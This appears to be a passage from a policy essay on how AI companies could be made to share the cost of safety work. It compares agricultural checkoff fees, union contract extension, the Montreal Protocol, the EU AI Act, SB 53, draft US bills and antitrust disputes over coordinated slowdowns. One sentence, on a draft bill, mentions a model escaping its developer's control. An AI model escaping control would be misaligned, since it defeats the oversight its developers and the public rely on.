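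Importers cast just over 1% of the votes, so the growers could have imposed the fee on them even if every importer had objected. Importers then paid about $2.1 million a year on products made with American cotton, although growers had already paid the fee on it. The law exempted this cotton, but importers would have spent more proving where it came from than the exemption was worth. If Forum members outnumbered the outsiders they wanted to charge, a vote among AI companies could likewise impose a fee over the outsiders' objections.

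The law gives objectors another chance every five years, when the Agriculture Department reviews whether to hold a new vote. *USDA Seeks Public Input on Critical 1990 Cotton Research and Promotion Program* describes the department's latest request for comments.

### What the cotton money achieved

Cotton growers seem to get good value from the program. Cotton Grower's *Analysis Shows Value of Cotton Research & Promotion Program* describes an evaluation that credited it with $3.60 in benefits to growers for every dollar they paid and a 3.2% increase in their revenue. PCCA's *Cotton Research and Promotion Program* dates those results to June 2017. An earlier evaluation, described in Farm Progress' *Cotton checkoff program clearly working well*, put the return at just over four to one.

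Even with a return of $3.60 to growers as a whole for each dollar paid, a selfish grower would have wanted the refund. A grower with a thousandth of the nation's crop gets back only about a third of a cent per dollar, because the rest of the benefit goes to other growers.

These estimates deserve some caution. The Cotton Board, which runs the program, has to arrange the evaluations itself, and the same economist, Oral Capps, worked on several of them. In 1996 the experts GAO consulted believed the program had helped but couldn't name a study that measured how much. Cotton use in the United States grew by about 6.6% a year both before and after 1992, so the extra money produced no obvious jump.

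### Paying for messages you disagree with

*United States v. United Foods* (Eldridge, 2003) describes a mushroom company that stopped paying its industry's fee in 1996. The fee paid for advertisements that promoted all mushrooms alike, but the company sold its own as better than other brands. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the fee violated the company's freedom of speech, because the fee mainly funded advertising and wasn't part of any broader regulation of the mushroom market.

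The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) reached the opposite result for beef. Ranchers paid a $1 fee for each animal they sold. Some objected to funding advertisements for beef in general because they wanted to persuade shoppers that American, grain-fed or Angus beef was superior. The Court upheld the fee because the secretary of agriculture had final approval over every word of the advertisements, which made them the government's own speech. Citizens can't refuse to fund government speech, just as they can't withhold taxes from a policy they oppose.

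A careful AI company forced to fund a campaign telling the public that AI was safe would object much as the mushroom grower did. A fee for testing or research would be less of a problem, but the Forum's briefs also express opinions that xAI may not share. After *Johanns*, a fee would be most likely to survive in court if it paid for work that a government agency controls or formed part of a wider system of regulation. Forum members would then lose some control over how the money is spent.

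### Union contracts that cover everyone

In France, about 10% of workers belong to a union, but collective contracts cover about 98%. Unions and employers' associations negotiate a contract for a whole industry, and the labor ministry can then extend it to every employer in that industry, including those that belong to no association. Under this compliance rule, a nonunion employer can't take customers from its rivals by paying less than the contract allows. Hirsch blamed that kind of competition for the decline of American unions.

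Extension gives French workers little reason to join a union, because they get the contract either way. Belgium also extends its contracts widely, yet close to half of Belgian workers belong to a union, perhaps because Belgian unions help pay out unemployment benefits.

The effect on employers can be the opposite. An employer that must follow the contract anyway has good reason to join the association that negotiates it. AI companies are like employers here because they would bear the cost of the standard. If a law made all six firms in the example do the safety work, each would get 8 whether or not it joined the consortium. The gap of 7 would disappear, and joining would cost only the dues. A firm would then join if it valued a vote on the standard more than the dues.

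This works only if the consortium has some influence over the legal standard. If a government agency wrote the rules alone, companies might prefer to lobby the agency directly.

### Trade limits on countries that stay out

National laws can't easily bind foreign companies, but the Montreal Protocol shows how a group of countries can pressure outsiders. The 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects everyone regardless of which countries pay for the phase-out. Its members agreed not to trade those chemicals with nonmembers, and later not to import certain products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A nonmember could avoid these limits by showing that it met the treaty's standards.

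Suppose that in the six-firm example each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 2. With three members, an outsider gets 9 from their safety work and loses 6, leaving 3. It would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out. With four members, an outsider gets 4 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins. Once five firms are in, no member gains by leaving.

The threat is therefore strong enough only once a good number of countries have joined. The treaty dealt with this by not taking effect until it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

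Every member of the United Nations has since joined. It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed, because the treaty also gave poorer countries money and extra time, and chemical companies developed substitutes. The example also assumes that members lose nothing by refusing to trade.

AI models would be harder to keep out than refrigerators, which customs officers can stop at the border, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Governments could still forbid banks, hospitals and their own agencies to use models that didn't meet the agreement's standard, and a foreign developer would then lose some of its best customers. AI companies shouldn't try this without governments, because a joint refusal to deal with a competitor could be an illegal boycott.

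### Europe's voluntary code and compulsory law

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a law that applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

*Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) describes the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to advanced models, and developers who follow it must identify risks in advance and reduce them.

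About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

Whether a company joins one agreement is a poor guide to whether it will accept another. Meta, a Forum member, rejected the code, while xAI, a nonmember, accepted the chapter that matters most for safety.

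Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice have an easier relationship with the regulator. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that signers could expect more legal certainty and that other companies would face more inspections. The law also requires the European Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. These benefits go only to signers, and they don't make outsiders more dangerous, since closer inspection should if anything make outsiders safer.

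Meta still has to meet the same legal duties, and xAI has to show in some other way that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright. A company that refuses to sign gives up a convenient way of proving that it obeys the law.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $200 billion, the maximum fine would be $6 billion. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will enforce the rules against a company like Meta.

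The system is also limited because the code leaves developers a good deal of room to decide which risks are acceptable. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, and Jackson notes that Apple, Google and Meta had all delayed or canceled AI products there. The company would lose European sales, but it could keep building the same model elsewhere.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

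SB 53 turns one of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety policy, into a legal duty even for large developers that never signed them. A company can no longer publish a policy and quietly ignore it. But it still writes the policy itself, and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons. The clauses in which OpenAI and others reserve the right to do less if rivals do less would probably be legal under SB 53, because a company that used one would still be following its own policy.

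New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's more closely. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

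In return, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, which could suspend much of SB 53. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Anthropic's own draft bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

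Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it makes compulsory | What it leaves to companies |
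|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Assessing and reducing serious risks | Whether to sign the code |
| SB 53 | In force | Publishing and following a safety policy, reporting incidents | What the policy says |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reporting | What the policy says |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Disclosing catastrophic risks, audits twice a year | Unclear |
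| Anthropic's bill | Draft | Outside evaluation | Choice of registered evaluator, probably |

The two drafts would go further than the state laws by making outside checks compulsory, so a nonmember like xAI would have to accept the same checks as a Forum member. But neither draft is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

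None of the American measures discussed here would make outsiders contribute to the Forum or to shared research. Legislators have focused on compliance, which makes sense if they worry more about careless releases than about unpaid dues.

### The fight over antitrust

Without a law that slows everyone down, AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law makes this risky. Competitors that agree to produce less can usually charge more, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that kind of agreement. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

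Nine days after Dario Amodei and several rivals backed a slower pace in September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Mark Zuckerberg had not backed the slower pace, citing liability and competition, according to Constantin's *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026). The White House Accord that Zuckerberg drafted later that month set no limit on speed, and antitrust may be one reason why.

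Companies want legal protection for two different activities, one of which is sharing warnings about threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July to create a narrow exemption for such sharing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year.

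The other activity is a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue one.

The case for an exemption is that legal uncertainty does harm even if no court rules against a safety agreement. Lawfare argues that cautious companies may avoid cooperating because they think enforcers might act, and that this is dangerous in an industry where competition already encourages cutting corners. It suggests a safe harbor modeled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* makes a similar case for joint testing and pooled resources.

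Critics think the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. Zephyr Teachout argues in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the fear of lawsuits already deters them from selling dangerous products. If the largest companies could collude, they might escape that pressure and gain a great deal of political power.

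Officials have sided with the critics so far. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One expert suggested that the Justice Department reply promptly when companies ask it to review a plan in advance, but opposed a general exemption because industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

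Such guidance has a precedent. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety, and describes four.

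The critics are largely right about threat information. Forum members have shared it since March 2025 without an exemption, so a narrow exemption would be useful reassurance at most.

The companies have stronger grounds for concern about a joint delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the Chamber's experts thought this decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Guidance alone may therefore not protect an agreement to hold back models.

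But an exemption would also be easiest to abuse in a joint delay. If six companies each put off a new model for six months, they would save money on training and keep charging full price for the old one. The delay could therefore be profitable even if it made nobody safer, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether profit or safety was the stronger motive.

A compliance rule avoids much of this antitrust problem. If the government required every developer to hold back a model that failed a test, the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other, and a court wouldn't have to guess at their motives. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, as Anthropic did in November.

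### What compulsion costs

Large companies could shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic's draft bill would regulate Anthropic itself, and its closest competitors would have good reason to offer drafts too. Teachout worries that the industry would find a special AI regulator easier to control than the existing mix of state attorneys general, private lawsuits and federal agencies. This is a good reason to be wary of overriding state laws. But the alternative, voluntary standards, is also open to industry influence, because Forum members write them without outside approval.

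Some industries write their own rules, which a government agency must approve. Brookings gives two examples, FINRA for stockbrokers and NERC for electricity companies. NERC's rules for preventing blackouts were voluntary for decades. In 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability rules compulsory. NERC still drafts them, and a federal commission approves them. An AI law could use the Forum in the same way, though the Forum would need to give outsiders a vote if it wrote rules for them.

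Small companies would find the same rules harder to afford. An audit program costing $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its main duties, so a small company with an unusually capable model could be as dangerous as a large one but face fewer checks.

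Legislators could also choose the wrong standard. SB 53 measures a model by the computing power used to train it. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less computing power, so an equally capable model could fall below the threshold. One of the Chamber's experts preferred agency guidance to legislation partly because an agency can change its guidance more easily. But that flexibility leaves companies less certain about what the rules will be next year.

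Developers abroad are the hardest to reach. The EU can fine a Chinese company that sells its models in Europe, but it has much less power over one that posts a model online and earns nothing in Europe. Strict rules at home could also push customers toward less careful foreign developers. In the earlier example where an outsider takes business worth 5 from every member, five firms that do the safety work end up with 0. A law could stop those five from quitting, but they would be no better off than if they had never had an agreement. People outside the industry might still be safer.
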